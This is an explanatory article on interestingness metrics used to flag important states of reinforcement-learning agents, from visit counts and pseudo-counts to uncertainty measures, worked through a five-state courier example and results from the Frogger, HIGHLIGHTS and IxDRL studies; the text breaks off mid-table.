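# Interestingness metrics for finding important states in reinforcement-learning agents

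## What a flagged state is and what the agent must record

Interestingness metrics are rules that score the situations a reinforcement-learning agent passes through, so that a person can look at a few of them instead of all of them. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. Training produces an agent that often acts very well, but it doesn't produce a description of what the agent will do in different situations or where it is weak. The metrics help people find moments from which they can work this out.

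At each step, the agent is in some *state*, meaning its situation as the agent represents it. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. This repeats until the run (or episode) ends. The task's designer sets the rewards, and training pushes the agent towards collecting as much reward as possible over the whole run. Training produces a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, which may assign probabilities to the actions. The recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run is a *trace*.

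Many algorithms also learn to estimate future reward. The *state value*, V(s), is the total future reward the agent expects from state s. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the total it expects after taking action a in state s. For an agent driving a car towards its motorway exit, the action values of leaving and of driving on differ by the reward it expects to lose by taking the detour.

A flagged state is a state as the agent represents it, which can leave out details of the environment. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of Frogger, an arcade game in which the player takes a frog across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs. The agent's state held only what was visible to the north, south, east and west of the frog, with each entry drawn from a list of six possibilities such as water,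 car or log. That allows at most 1,296 states, however many different screens the game can produce. A metric that flags one of these states therefore flags every screen with the same four entries.

### Too much to watch

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give two reasons why replaying an agent's full traces is a poor way to get to know it. Much of what an agent encounters is dull, such as an hour in which a self-driving car sits in traffic. Long recordings also take more time than people are willing to spend, so viewers give up early or stop paying attention, and may miss the important states.

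In the Frogger study, the best agent played 2,000 test games averaging 288 steps each. Watching them all would take about 38 hours at the playback speed of the study's video clips, which show 21 steps in about five seconds. Most of the summaries that Sequeira and Gervasio showed participants contained four such clips, about 20 seconds in all.

One way to choose the 20 seconds is to score each state with an interestingness metric and flag the states with the most extreme scores. Simpler methods are to take the first few stretches of play or to pick stretches at random, which mostly turns up the states the agent meets most often. Amir and Amir used both as baselines. Their worry about such samples also applies to the self-driving car, since a viewer who saw only uninterrupted motorway driving would have little idea what the car does when another vehicle cuts into its lane.

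### A term from data mining

Sequeira and Gervasio borrowed the term "interestingness" from association-rule mining, which searches large databases for items that tend to occur together. They use it for aspects of an agent's history that are *potentially* relevant. Association-rule mining, like an agent's history, can yield too much to review. Tan and Kumar (2000) explain in *Interestingness Measures for Association Patterns* that the standard algorithms search exhaustively, so they often return a very large number of patterns that someone then has to prune or rank.

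A common illustration of interestingness is a perhaps apocryphal story about Wal-Mart, which McGarry (2005) retells in *A survey of interestingness measures for knowledge discovery*. The company's sales records linked purchases of nappies and beer, apparently because young fathers sent out for nappies also bought beer for themselves, and the shops moved the beer next to the baby aisle. A rule linking nappies with baby food would be at least as accurate but would interest nobody. McGarry distinguishes objective measures of interestingness, which use only the statistical properties of a pattern, from subjective ones, which also depend on what the user already believes or wants.

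Objective measures are easier to apply because nobody has to write down the user's beliefs first. In *Are We Really Discovering "Interesting" Knowledge From Data?*, Freitas (2006) reviewed the evidence that these measures pick out what people find interesting and found it weak. In one project, the software produced 29,050 rules, of which the user considered 220 interesting or unexpected. In another, researchers compared 39 objective measures with a user's ratings of rules from a hepatitis dataset, and the highest correlation was only 0.48. Results elsewhere were better but inconsistent. Across eight datasets with one user each, 31 of 88 correlations were 0.6 or higher, and no measure did well on all eight datasets.

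This caution also applies to agents. Almost all the metrics for reinforcement learning are objective in McGarry's sense, meaning that they use the agent's records and ignore what the viewer expects or already knows. (An exception, in the appendix to Sequeira and Gervasio's paper, compares the agent's values with external domain knowledge.) A high score is therefore a guess that a person will learn something from the state, and only studies with people can test it.

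### Summaries and explanations

Two lines of work have shaped the field. The first, from the California research institute SRI International, began when Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) proposed, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, to analyse an agent's history at three levels: the task, the agent's behaviour in it, and combinations of the two. The 2020 Frogger paper developed the scheme and tested part of it on people, and Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, extended it to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables of values. The second line, the strategy summaries of Ofra Amir and colleagues, started with the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which selects states by how much the choice of action matters there. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, set out a general framework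 for such summaries. The two lines overlap a good deal, since the SRI group adopted the short video clips of HIGHLIGHTS and mainly added further reasons for choosing a moment, such as its rarity or the agent's uncertainty in it.

Both lines of work try to convey a whole policy rather than explain one decision. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with a medical agent. A local explanation would set out, after the fact, why the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A global summary would show which treatments the agent would assign to patients in a range of conditions, and is meant for a clinician who is still deciding whether and when to rely on the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, sorts methods by whether they target a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and places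 both lines of work among the policy summaries.

A flagged state gives people something to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. Sequeira and Gervasio say that their interestingness elements (their name for the kinds of situation their analyses flag) and the resulting videos "*are not* explanations". The analyses also don't show whether anything is wrong with the agent or how to fix it. If a clip shows a frog hesitating at the kerb, the viewer still has to work out whether the frog's vision is poor, its rewards are badly set or the traffic really is that dangerous.

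### A courier with five states

To illustrate these quantities, this section uses the courier, an invented robot that carries a parcel along a fixed route from the Dock through a Corridor to a Fork, over a Bridge and out by a Gate to its goal. The courier has three actions in each of the five states, and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Each step gives a reward of -1, except that reaching the goal gives +20 and falling from the Bridge gives -20. Either of these ends the run. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward ten steps away counts as much as an immediate one.

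The last column of the table counts how often the courier took each action across 100 runs. During these runs, the courier sometimes explored, trying actions other than the one it currently rated best.

| State | Action | Leads to | Reward | Action value Q(s,a) | Times taken n(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | forward | Corridor | -1 | 16 | 120 |
| Dock | stay put (idle) | Dock | -1 | 15 | 30 |
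| Dock | stay put (turn round) | Dock | -1 | 15 | 30 |
| Corridor | forward | Fork | -1 | 17 | 100 |
| Corridor | back | Dock | -1 | 15 | 20 |
| Corridor | wait | Corridor | -1 | 16 | 40 |
| Fork | left | Bridge | -1 | 18 | 50 |
| Fork | right | Bridge | -1 | 18 | 50 |
| Fork | wait | Fork | -1 | 17 | 20 |
| Bridge | forward | Gate | -1 | 19 | 95 |
| Bridge | wait | Bridge | -1 | 18 | 15 |
| Bridge | sideways | fall, run ends | -20 | -20 | 10 |
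| Gate | forward | goal, run ends | +20 | 20 | 90 |
| Gate | back | Bridge | -1 | 18 | 5 |
| Gate | wait | Gate | -1 | 19 | 5 |

The action values follow from a rule that Sequeira and Gervasio give in its general form:

Q(s,a) = r + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,b)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, assuming the agent acts as well as it can from then on. In the courier example, γ = 1 and each action has only one outcome, so the rule simplifies to Q(s,a) = r + V(s′), where V(s′) is the highest action value in the next state.

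Going forward at the Gate gives +20 and ends the run, so its value is 20. No other action there does better, so V(Gate) is also 20. Going forward on the Bridge gives -1 and leads to the Gate, so its value is -1 + 20 = 19. Stepping sideways ends the run at once with -20. Going back from the Corridor gives -1 and leads to the Dock, whose value is 16, so the value of going back is 15. The state values along the route are 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. The first matches the total reward of a courier that makes no detour, which takes four steps at -1 and a fifth at +20.

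A real agent learns these numbers from experience instead of calculating them by algebra. In Q-learning, the algorithm behind the Frogger agents, each step moves an estimate towards what the agent has just experienced. Saulières gives the new Q(s,a) as the old one plus α times (r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)), where the learning rate α sets the size of the change. Suppose that α is 0.5, that all estimates start at zero and that the courier walks straight to the goal. After the first run, the estimate for going forward at the Gate is 10, but the estimate for going forward on the Bridge is -0.5, because the Gate still had a value of zero when the courier stepped off the Bridge. On the second run, the Bridge estimate rises to 4.25. The effect of the goal reward spreads backwards through the table, at first by one state per run, and the estimates settle near the values above only after many runs.

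This delay is one reason rewards alone are a poor guide to the important moments. The courier earns -1 for crossing the Bridge, the same as for idling at the Dock. Sequeira and Gervasio likewise point out that in reinforcement learning generally, an action can be decisive and carry no positive reward of its own. The consequences show up only in the learned values, so most metrics need more than a plain trace.

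### The data behind the scores

Sequeira and Gervasio list what their analyses need. The Bridge serves as the example in the last column.

| Quantity | Meaning | Where it comes from | On the Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| n(s) | visits to state s | counter | 120 |
| n(s,a) | times the agent took action a in s | counter | forward: 95 |
| n(s,a,s′) | times that action led to state s′ | counter | forward to Gate: 95 |
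| P̂(s′\|s,a) | estimated chance that a leads from s to s′ | n(s,a,s′) divided by n(s,a) | 95/95 = 1 |
| Q(s,a) | action value | learned in training | forward: 19 |
| V(s) | state value | highest Q(s,a) in s | 19 |

An algorithm such as Q-learning already produces Q, and V follows from it. The agent must also keep the counters, but this takes little computation because it only adds one to a few entries at each step. The appendix to the 2020 paper adds some optional records: when the agent last met a state, its average reward for each action, and its average prediction error, which is the gap between an action value and the estimate of that value based on the next step.

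Different metrics use different rows. Visit counts are enough to find common and rare states, while measures of the agent's uncertainty require action counts or the policy's probabilities. Comparing the actions within a state requires Q, and finding local highs and lows requires V and the observed transitions. HIGHLIGHTS requires no counters. Amir and Amir assume access to the agent's policy and action values, run the agent in simulation (50 runs in their experiments) and score each state as the agent reaches it. They chose this design to save time and memory, and they note that it could be built into the agent's own learning process.

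The list changes for agents that use neural networks. Tables of counts work when states recur, as the courier's five do, but an agent that takes in raw images may rarely see the same input twice. Sequeira and Gervasio suggested in 2020 that a separate model of how familiar an input is could replace the count. The other available data depend on the algorithm, and *IxDRL* distinguishes four families. Policy-gradient methods supply a probability for each action. Value-based methods supply V or Q. Model-based methods learn to predict the next observation and reward, and distributional methods estimate a distribution of possible returns instead of a single figure.

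Any given agent supports only some of the metrics, because no family of algorithms provides all the data they need. In the toolkit's demonstrations, the agents were trained with a policy-gradient algorithm that doesn't produce action values, so Sequeira and Gervasio used differences between action probabilities for the measure that should compare the best and worst action values. The two quantities can differ, because a policy can give one action a much higher probability than another that is only slightly worse.

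### Training logs and test logs

The same agent can produce very different records depending on when it is logged. During training, the agent explores and makes mistakes, and its policy keeps changing. After training, the policy is fixed and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Sequeira and Gervasio let the user of their system choose when to log. Data from training can show difficulties that the agent has since overcome. Data collected afterwards may miss them but represent the finished policy better. A log can also cover both phases.

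The courier's 100 runs contain 680 steps. Ninety runs reached the goal and ten ended in a fall, and the average total reward was 10.2 per run. V(Dock), the value of the state where every run begins, is 16. It is higher than this average because it is calculated for the best action at every step from the Dock onwards, while the logged runs also include the waiting, backtracking and falls that came with exploration.

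Suppose the courier makes another 100 runs after training, always taking a highest-valued action. Every run takes five steps and earns 16. The courier visits each state exactly 100 times, so visit counts no longer distinguish the Dock from the Gate. In four of the five states, the courier always takes the same action. At the Fork, where left and right tie at 18, the action counts depend only on how the program breaks ties. The courier never falls from the Bridge, so this log alone gives no evidence that a fall is possible. The action values are the same as before, including the -20 for stepping sideways. Scores based on counts can therefore change completely with the choice of log, while scores based on learned values keep what the agent learned in training.

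HIGHLIGHTS uses simulations of the agent under the policy to be summarised, and *IxDRL* likewise runs a trained policy several times from different starting conditions. For Frogger, however, Sequeira and Gervasio computed their scores from 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games combined, but took the video clips only from the test games. They did not want viewers to mistake errors made during exploration for lasting weaknesses, and they wanted to show how the trained agent handled situations that had been rare or uncertain during learning. As a result, a state can be flagged because of events in training but appear rarely or never in the test games.

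## Visitation frequency: common and rare states

The simplest interestingness metric is the visit count, n(s). Sequeira and Gervasio offer two rules for using it to find frequent and infrequent situations. A threshold rule flags every state whose count lies above or below a fixed number. A ranking rule flags the k states with the highest or lowest counts. Both rules also work on state-action pairs, n(s,a), and transitions, n(s,a,s′).

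The courier's 100 exploratory runs give these counts:

| State | Visits n(s) | Share of all 680 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 180 | 26% |
| Corridor | 160 | 24% |
| Fork | 120 | 18% |
| Bridge | 120 | 18% |
| Gate | 100 | 15% |

With k = 1, the ranking rule flags the Dock as frequent and the Gate as infrequent. Not much can go wrong in either place. The Dock has a high count because every run starts there and the courier spent 60 steps idling or turning round. The Gate has a low count because it comes last and ten runs ended in a fall before reaching it. The Bridge, the only place where the courier can fall, has the same count as the Fork, where left and right lead to the same place.

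A ranking rule always returns k states, even if none of them is rare. The Gate, for example, accounts for 15% of all visits. A threshold of 50 visits would flag no states here, which seems more sensible, but someone has to choose a threshold that suits the length of the log. For Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio counted states with at least 15,000 visits as frequent and those with 150 or fewer as infrequent. Their log held 4,000 games of at most 300 steps, so a frequent state took up at least 1.25% of an agent's steps, and an infrequent one came up on average at most about once in 27 games.

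Counting state-action pairs makes the danger on the Bridge easier to find. The rarest pairs are going back and waiting at the Gate (5 each), followed by stepping sideways on the Bridge (10), so a rule with k = 3 would include the fall. Transition counts add nothing for the courier, whose actions always have the same result. They would matter if, say, the wind had blown it off the Bridge on 2 of its 95 forward steps. That transition would be rare even though both the state and the action are common.

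### The case for showing each kind

Frequent states show typical behaviour, including how the agent handles situations that recur, as in games where the player has several lives. Clips picked at random do much the same. The three agents in the Frogger study show how informative this can be. The optimised agent, which played best, could see cars at a moderate distance. The high-vision agent saw them from much farther away and crossed the road very cautiously. The fear-water agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, while the others lost 200.

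The optimised agent's frequent states were on both the road and the river, while the high-vision agent's were on the road, with cars in view. The fear-water agent's frequent states were on the road and the strip of grass before the river, which is consistent with it never getting a frog to a lilypad. Common states therefore show roughly how far each agent gets. In the user study, people who saw clips of these states judged fairly well where two of the three agents spent their time.

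Rare states may be important because the agent has had little practice in them. Its value estimates there rest on few samples and can be far off, as the courier's were after its first run. Rare states can also be dangerous ones that the agent has learned to avoid. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that an agent working alongside a person could ask for guidance in situations it has rarely seen.

### Four reasons for a low count

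Sequeira and Gervasio mention several reasons an agent may rarely visit a state. The agent may not have explored it enough, or may have done so badly there that it learned to avoid it. The state may be new or rare in the environment. Or it may be hard to reach and irrelevant, like a remote corner of a maze that isn't on the way to the exit.

Suppose that the courier's world had four more places and that the courier visited each of them four times.

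| Place | Why it has four visits | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Side street off the Corridor | The courier stopped exploring before it found out where the street leads | Train it there for longer |
| Icy kerb near the Bridge | The courier slipped every time and now walks round it | Check that the detour is reasonable |
| Flooded Fork | Rain floods the Fork in four runs out of 100 | Test the courier in more floods |
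| Loft above the Dock | The climb is long and the loft is empty | None |

Any rule that uses only n(s) must treat these four places alike, although they call for very different responses. Other records can help distinguish them. The kerb would have low learned values. The transition counts would show that the action leading to the flooded Fork usually leads to the dry one, which suggests that the flooded Fork is rare because of chance in the environment. The side street and the loft are harder to tell apart because the courier knows too little about the street to value it properly. Separating them would take more exploration or a person with a map.

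The Frogger results have the same problem. Of the 194 states the fear-water agent encountered, 35 (18%) were infrequent, compared with 8 of 348 (2%) for the optimised agent. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the difference partly to avoidance, since the fear-water agent quickly learned not to jump onto logs. They could recognise this because they had set the river penalty themselves. Someone with only the counts could just as well have concluded that the agent needed more training on the river.

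A state can also be rare because of conditions in another part of the environment. The high-vision agent was rarely on logs near the left edge of the river because of traffic on the road. Most cars in this version of Frogger enter from the left, and near that edge the agent couldn't see them coming, so it crossed the road on the right and reached the river on the right as well. It had no particular trouble with the logs on the left.

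### Coverage, dispersion and recency

Three related measures use the same kind of log. Two of them describe the whole history instead of scoring single states.

*Coverage* is the share of possible states that the agent has visited at least once. For the courier it is 5/5, or 1. This definition follows Sequeira and Gervasio's wording rather than the formula in their appendix, which adds up visits instead of counting visited states and would give the courier a coverage of 136. Coverage matters because the log contains no clips of unvisited states, so a count-based summary can't show the situations least familiar to the agent. Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, since some combinations of features can't occur, such as a frog having a car to its north and a lilypad to its south.

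*Dispersion* is the evenness of the visits. Evenness is entropy divided by its maximum:

evenness = −Σ p(s) ln p(s) / ln N

Here p(s) is the share of visits that went to state s, and N is the number of states. The result is 0 if all visits went to one state and 1 if every state received the same number. The courier's exploratory runs score 0.99. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that dispersion can indicate how exploratory an agent was, but the trained courier scores 1 because its visit counts are equal, even though it no longer explores.

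*Recency* scores a single state s by τ(s), the agent's record of the last time step at which it met s. Sequeira and Gervasio call states with a low τ(s) "ancient situations". In the Frogger study, these were states that an agent had last met in the first 40% of its history, which falls within training.

| Frogger agent | Distinct states met | Dispersion | Frequent states | Infrequent states | Ancient states |
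|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 348 | 0.78 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| High-vision | 390 | 0.78 | 19 | 20 | 6 |
| Fear-water | 194 | 0.73 | 14 | 35 | 16 |

These agents visited 27%, 30% and 15% of the 1,296 states that the features allow. Sequeira and Gervasio report lower coverage (9%, 9% and 6%), which implies more possible states.

Recency helps resolve some of the ambiguity in low counts. Four visits spread evenly over the log suggest a situation that the environment occasionally produces, while four near the start suggest one that the agent stopped visiting. But recency doesn't show why the agent stopped. The Frogger agents explored less as training went on, so a state they reached only by exploring would have been last visited long ago, whether it was deadly or useless.

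### When no state occurs twice

Counts are of little use when states rarely recur. With camera images, for example, a slight change in the light makes a new state. If the courier's state were its position in millimetres and its exact battery charge, the 680 steps might produce 680 different states with one visit each, and counts could not then separate common states from rare ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, says that methods based on counts are not directly useful in large domains.

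Researchers tackled this problem in work on exploration, where the agent earns a bonus reward for visiting states with low counts. One solution is a *density model*, which learns to assign a probability to any observation, including one it has never seen. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare and colleagues (2016) showed how to turn these probabilities into something like a count, which they named the *pseudo-count*.

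Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to observation x, and let ρ′ be the probability it gives to x after training on x once more. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n, where N is the number of times x had occurred and n is the total number of observations. One more occurrence would raise both numbers by 1, so ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). The method treats N and n as unknowns and solves the two equations:

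N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For the Bridge, ρ is 120/680 and ρ′ is 121/681, and the formula gives exactly 120. For a model of images, suppose a picture the agent has never seen has a probability of 0.010 (ρ), which rises to 0.012 (ρ′) after one viewing. Its pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.988 / 0.002, or about 5. The pseudo-count is above zero because the model has already been trained on similar pictures. A large jump from ρ to ρ′ means the model learned a lot from the picture, and it makes the pseudo-count small.

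The result depends on the density model. The model must not assign an observation a lower probability after training on it, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model's rate of learning must decay over time. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that if the model also comes to match the observed distribution in the long run, the ratio of pseudo-count to true count is guaranteed to converge to a finite limit for every state. That limit need not be 1, and if it differs between states, ranking them by pseudo-count can give a different order from ranking them by visits.

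These methods were built to make agents explore better, and the exploration results don't show whether a low pseudo-count also marks a moment that a person would learn from. Disagreement between several learned models may also be a sign of unfamiliarity, but it belongs with the measures of uncertainty.

A cruder solution is to group similar states and count visits to each group. One method converts each state into a short code, called a hash, and counts how often each code comes up. The Frogger agents' four-feature state already groups situations in this way.

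Grouping also makes counts usable for agents built on language models, whose records, or traces, consist of messages and calls to software tools. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) labels each message with a type of activity, such as searching or editing, and merges all points in the traces that follow the same activity. The result is an automaton, a map of states and the observed steps between them. The automaton for 2,000 traces of a coding agent had 25 states, although 82% of the traces followed a unique path. On the same data, an older algorithm called RPNI still had 59,510 states when it reached its two-minute limit, and most of them had too few visits for reliable estimates.

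Which states count as rare depends on how they are grouped. Merging the courier's Fork and Bridge into one state called "outdoors" would give it 240 visits, making it the most frequent state and hiding the fall inside it. Very fine groups bring back the original problem of states that are visited only once.

### Places that many routes pass through

A doorway can be important to an agent that spends only one step in it. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) look for such places, which they call *strategic states*. Their method counts routes rather than visits, so strategic states differ from frequent states, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve counting.

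It begins with the probability of moving from one state to another in a single step under the agent's policy. From these probabilities it finds the most likely path between every pair of states, and it groups states that likely paths connect into clusters, or *meta-states*. Each state s then gets a score for its cluster Φ:

C(s,Φ) = the number of pairs (s′, s″), with s′ inside Φ and s″ outside it, whose most likely path passes through s

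Paths that start at s don't count. When the method picks several strategic states in one cluster, it also subtracts a penalty for states that are close together, to spread them out. In the cluster that contains the goal, the goal is the only strategic state.

Suppose the Dock, Corridor and Fork form one cluster, with the Bridge and Gate outside it. Four paths lead from the Dock or the Corridor to the Bridge or the Gate, and all four pass through the Fork, so the Fork scores 4. The Corridor lies on the two paths from the Dock and on neither path from the Fork, so it scores 2. The Dock scores 0. The three states rank in the opposite order by visit count (180 for the Dock, 160 for the Corridor and 120 for the Fork).

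Luss and colleagues illustrate their method with a grid of four rooms and a goal in the top right corner. The clusters matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors. In the two rooms next to the goal room, the first strategic state was the door that led straight to it. Strategic states therefore depend on the policy, unlike *bottlenecks*, an older idea that researchers use to help agents learn. Bottlenecks come from random walks through the environment, so they are the same whatever the agent has learned to do. In games with too many states to list, the method considers only states within a few moves of a starting position (six or eight in the experiments), so the explanation covers only that neighbourhood.

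A small user study supports the approach. Luss and colleagues trained one policy to eat all the food in a reduced version of Pacman and another to hunt the ghost. They then asked people with technical backgrounds to identify the policy from an explanation. They received 37 responses and removed five probable duplicates. Participants answered correctly more often with strategic states than with a display of decision rules that grouped states by action (p = 0.01). They marked under 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, against more than 25% of the rule displays. The study didn't test explanations made of frequent states, so it doesn't show that strategic states explain more than frequent ones do.

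### Visits and importance in language-model agents

Cho and colleagues compared visits with a measure of importance. They removed one state at a time from their automaton and recorded how much its *replay fitness* fell. Replay fitness is the share of steps in a trace that the automaton can follow, averaged over traces. A "fitness drop" of 0.979 means that without the state, the automaton could no longer follow about 98% of the steps in an average trace. The drop does not measure lost reward or task success, because nobody reran the agent without the state.

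| Dataset | State (last activity) | Share of visits | Fitness drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (coding) | system message | 1.9% | 1.000 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | user message | 1.9% | 0.979 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | command-line call | 21.3% | 0.958 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | tool output | 47.2% | 0.937 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | user message | 49.9% | 0.999 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | edit | 16.6% | 0.344 |
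| SWE-agent (coding) | search | 11.5% | 0.208 |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | user message | 11.7% | 1.000 |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | click | 72.0% | 0.710 |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | type | 10.2% | 0.102 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that importance is not proportional to visit frequency, and the SWE-smith and Mind2Web figures support this. In SWE-agent, however, the three states rank in the same order by importance and by visit frequency. The SWE-smith result also has a mundane explanation. Its test traces average 55 steps, so a state with 1.9% of the visits occurs about once per trace. The system and user messages are presumably the instructions that open each trace, and the replay can hardly begin without them. Their importance is therefore little evidence that the agent makes difficult decisions there.

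Replay fitness also did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random pair of one failed and one successful run correctly, was about 0.50, the same as guessing. A classifier that combined each state's visit frequency, error rate and message lengths with measures of how surprising the steps were did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.941 on the dataset where it did best.

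High visit counts were as ambiguous as low ones. In SWE-smith, failed runs repeated the loop of editing code and reading the result more often than successful runs did (an average of 8.4 visits versus 5.1), which suggests that the agent was stuck. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, successful runs looped more, returning to earlier states an average of 9.9 times versus 6.4 for failed runs. Cho and colleagues interpret this as productive exploration.

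## Uncertainty about actions, outcomes and the environment

Visit counts show where an agent has been, but not whether it knew what to do there. Several metrics are meant to measure this as uncertainty, a term that covers three different things. The agent's choice of action in a state can vary from one visit to the next. The agent can lack experience of a situation, which is *epistemic* uncertainty and shrinks with more data. Chance in the environment can make the same action lead to different outcomes, which is *aleatoric* uncertainty and remains however much data the agent collects. One kind can occur without the others. For example, the courier often varies its choice at the Fork, although it knows both routes well and neither involves chance.

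### Spread in the choice of action

Sequeira and Gervasio measure the spread of an agent's actions with the same evenness formula they use for the spread of its visits. They replace the shares of visits with π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and set N to the number of actions. At the Fork, the courier went left 50 times, went right 50 times and waited 20 times, so the probabilities are 0.417, 0.417 and 0.167. Their entropy is 1.03, and dividing by ln 3 (about 1.10) gives an evenness of 0.94.

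| State | Times each action was taken | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 120, 30, 30 | 0.79 |
| Corridor | 100, 20, 40 | 0.82 |
| Fork | 50, 50, 20 | 0.94 |
| Bridge | 95, 15, 10 | 0.59 |
| Gate | 90, 5, 5 | 0.36 |

The probabilities can come from action counts, the policy itself or action values. For Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio used counts, dividing n(s,a) by n(s), because counts preserve traces of situations that were hard to learn. They also suggest using normalised action values, but the result depends on how they are normalised. Dividing each value by the total fails on the Bridge, where the -20 for stepping sideways would become a negative probability. Subtracting the lowest value in the state first avoids this, but then the Bridge (39, 38, 0) and the Fork (1, 1, 0) both have an evenness of 0.63, even though the worst action is disastrous on the Bridge and only slightly wasteful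 at the Fork.

*IxDRL* defines the corresponding metric, *Confidence*, as 1 − 2 × evenness. It runs from −1, when all actions are equally likely, to 1, when the agent always takes the same one. With the probabilities from the table, the courier's Confidence is −0.87 at the Fork and 0.28 at the Gate. For continuous actions, such as the force applied to a robot's joint, the toolkit replaces evenness with another measure of dispersion.

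Sequeira and Gervasio interpret high evenness as doubt. In their example, an agent commanding a group of units meets a larger enemy force than any it met in training, and spreads its choices more evenly across actions because it isn't sure what to do. Such moments could be good times for the agent to ask a person for help, or could show where it needs more training. Low evenness would mark parts of the task that the agent has learned well.

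At the Fork, left and right are equally good and the courier has tried each 50 times, yet this interpretation implies that the Fork is where it most needs help. The Fork's score is high partly because the two actions have different names. If the log recorded both as "go to the Bridge", the Fork's evenness would fall to 0.65. Merging the two ways of staying put at the Dock would raise the Dock's evenness from 0.79 to 0.92 and make it the most "uncertain" state.

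Evenness based on counts also tends to overstate the agent's certainty in the states where it has least experience. A state that the agent has visited once has an evenness of 0, because the agent can have taken only one action there. With two visits and three available actions, the highest possible evenness is 0.63.

Exploration distorts the counts in the other direction. The Frogger agents chose actions with a *softmax* rule, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. The temperature, which controls how random the choices are, fell from about 20 in the first training game to about 0.2 by the thousandth. A state that an agent visited mainly in early games could keep a high evenness long after the agent had settled on an action.

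More training doesn't always remove the spread either. *RLInspect* (2024), which describes a tool for assessing reinforcement-learning algorithms, defines an agent's confidence as 1 minus the entropy of its policy and states that it should approach 1 as training converges. But a fully trained courier that breaks ties at random would never have a confidence near 1 at the Fork.

### Lack of experience

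*IxDRL* estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several models. Some algorithms train an *ensemble*, a group of models that each predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. The models learn separately, usually from different random samples of the agent's stored experience. Their predictions should be similar where there is plenty of data, but tend to differ where there is little, because they then depend more on which samples each model was trained on.

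*Familiarity* turns this disagreement into a score:

Familiarity = 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(s′ᵢ, s′ⱼ)

Here K is the number of models, s′ᵢ is the next state that model i predicts, and d is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. The sum counts each pair of models twice, once in each direction. Suppose the courier has three models. On the Bridge, they all predict that going forward leads to the Gate, so every distance is 0 and Familiarity is 1. In a side street that the courier has barely explored, the distances between their predictions might be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The sum is then 4.2, and Familiarity is 1 − (2/9) × 4.2, or about 0.07.

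Chance alone shouldn't produce a low score. If a coin toss decided where the courier ended up, models with enough data would all predict the same average outcome, or the same probabilities if they were built to predict distributions. Their predictions would match even though none could predict a particular toss.

Familiarity has an advantage over visit counts when states rarely recur, because models can make good predictions for a new state that resembles old ones. But models with similar designs can also make the same mistake in an unfamiliar state, and their agreement would then make the state seem familiar. Familiarity also concerns only predictions of what will happen next. An agent may predict the result of every move in a board game perfectly and still have little idea which move is best.

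Sequeira and Gervasio demonstrated the toolkit on three agents, but only one had an ensemble, so the toolkit could calculate Familiarity only for that agent. It controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, and its average Familiarity was close to 1. Of the other two agents, one played Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and the other fought a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II.

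### Chance in the environment

An ordinary action value is an average, so it doesn't show how much the outcomes vary. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal by a short path along a cliff edge or by a longer, safe path. At each step along the edge, there is a 5% chance that the wind knocks the agent off. The cliff path earns 4.8 points on average and the safe path always earns 4, so an agent that considers only averages takes the cliff path.

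Distributional methods keep this information by learning a probability for each possible total reward, or return. *IxDRL* calculates *Stochasticity* from the spread of these distributions, using an index that Robert Leik proposed in 1966. The index, D, starts from the cumulative probabilities. Let cₖ be the probability of getting the k-th lowest return or less, and let dₖ be the smaller of cₖ and 1 − cₖ. With K possible returns,

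D = 2 Σ dₖ / (K − 1)

Stochasticity = the average over actions of 1 − 4 |D − 0.5|

D is 0 if one return is certain, about 0.5 if all returns are equally likely, and 1 if the lowest and highest returns each have a probability of 0.5. The second formula converts D to a scale from -1 to 1. Suppose that wind sometimes blows the courier off the Bridge when it goes forward, and that its learned distribution has five possible returns: -20, -10, 0, 10 and 20. For simplicity, a fall counts as -20 and a safe crossing as 20.

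| Chance of a fall | D | Score for going forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | -1 |
| 5% | 0.1 | -0.6 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | -1 |

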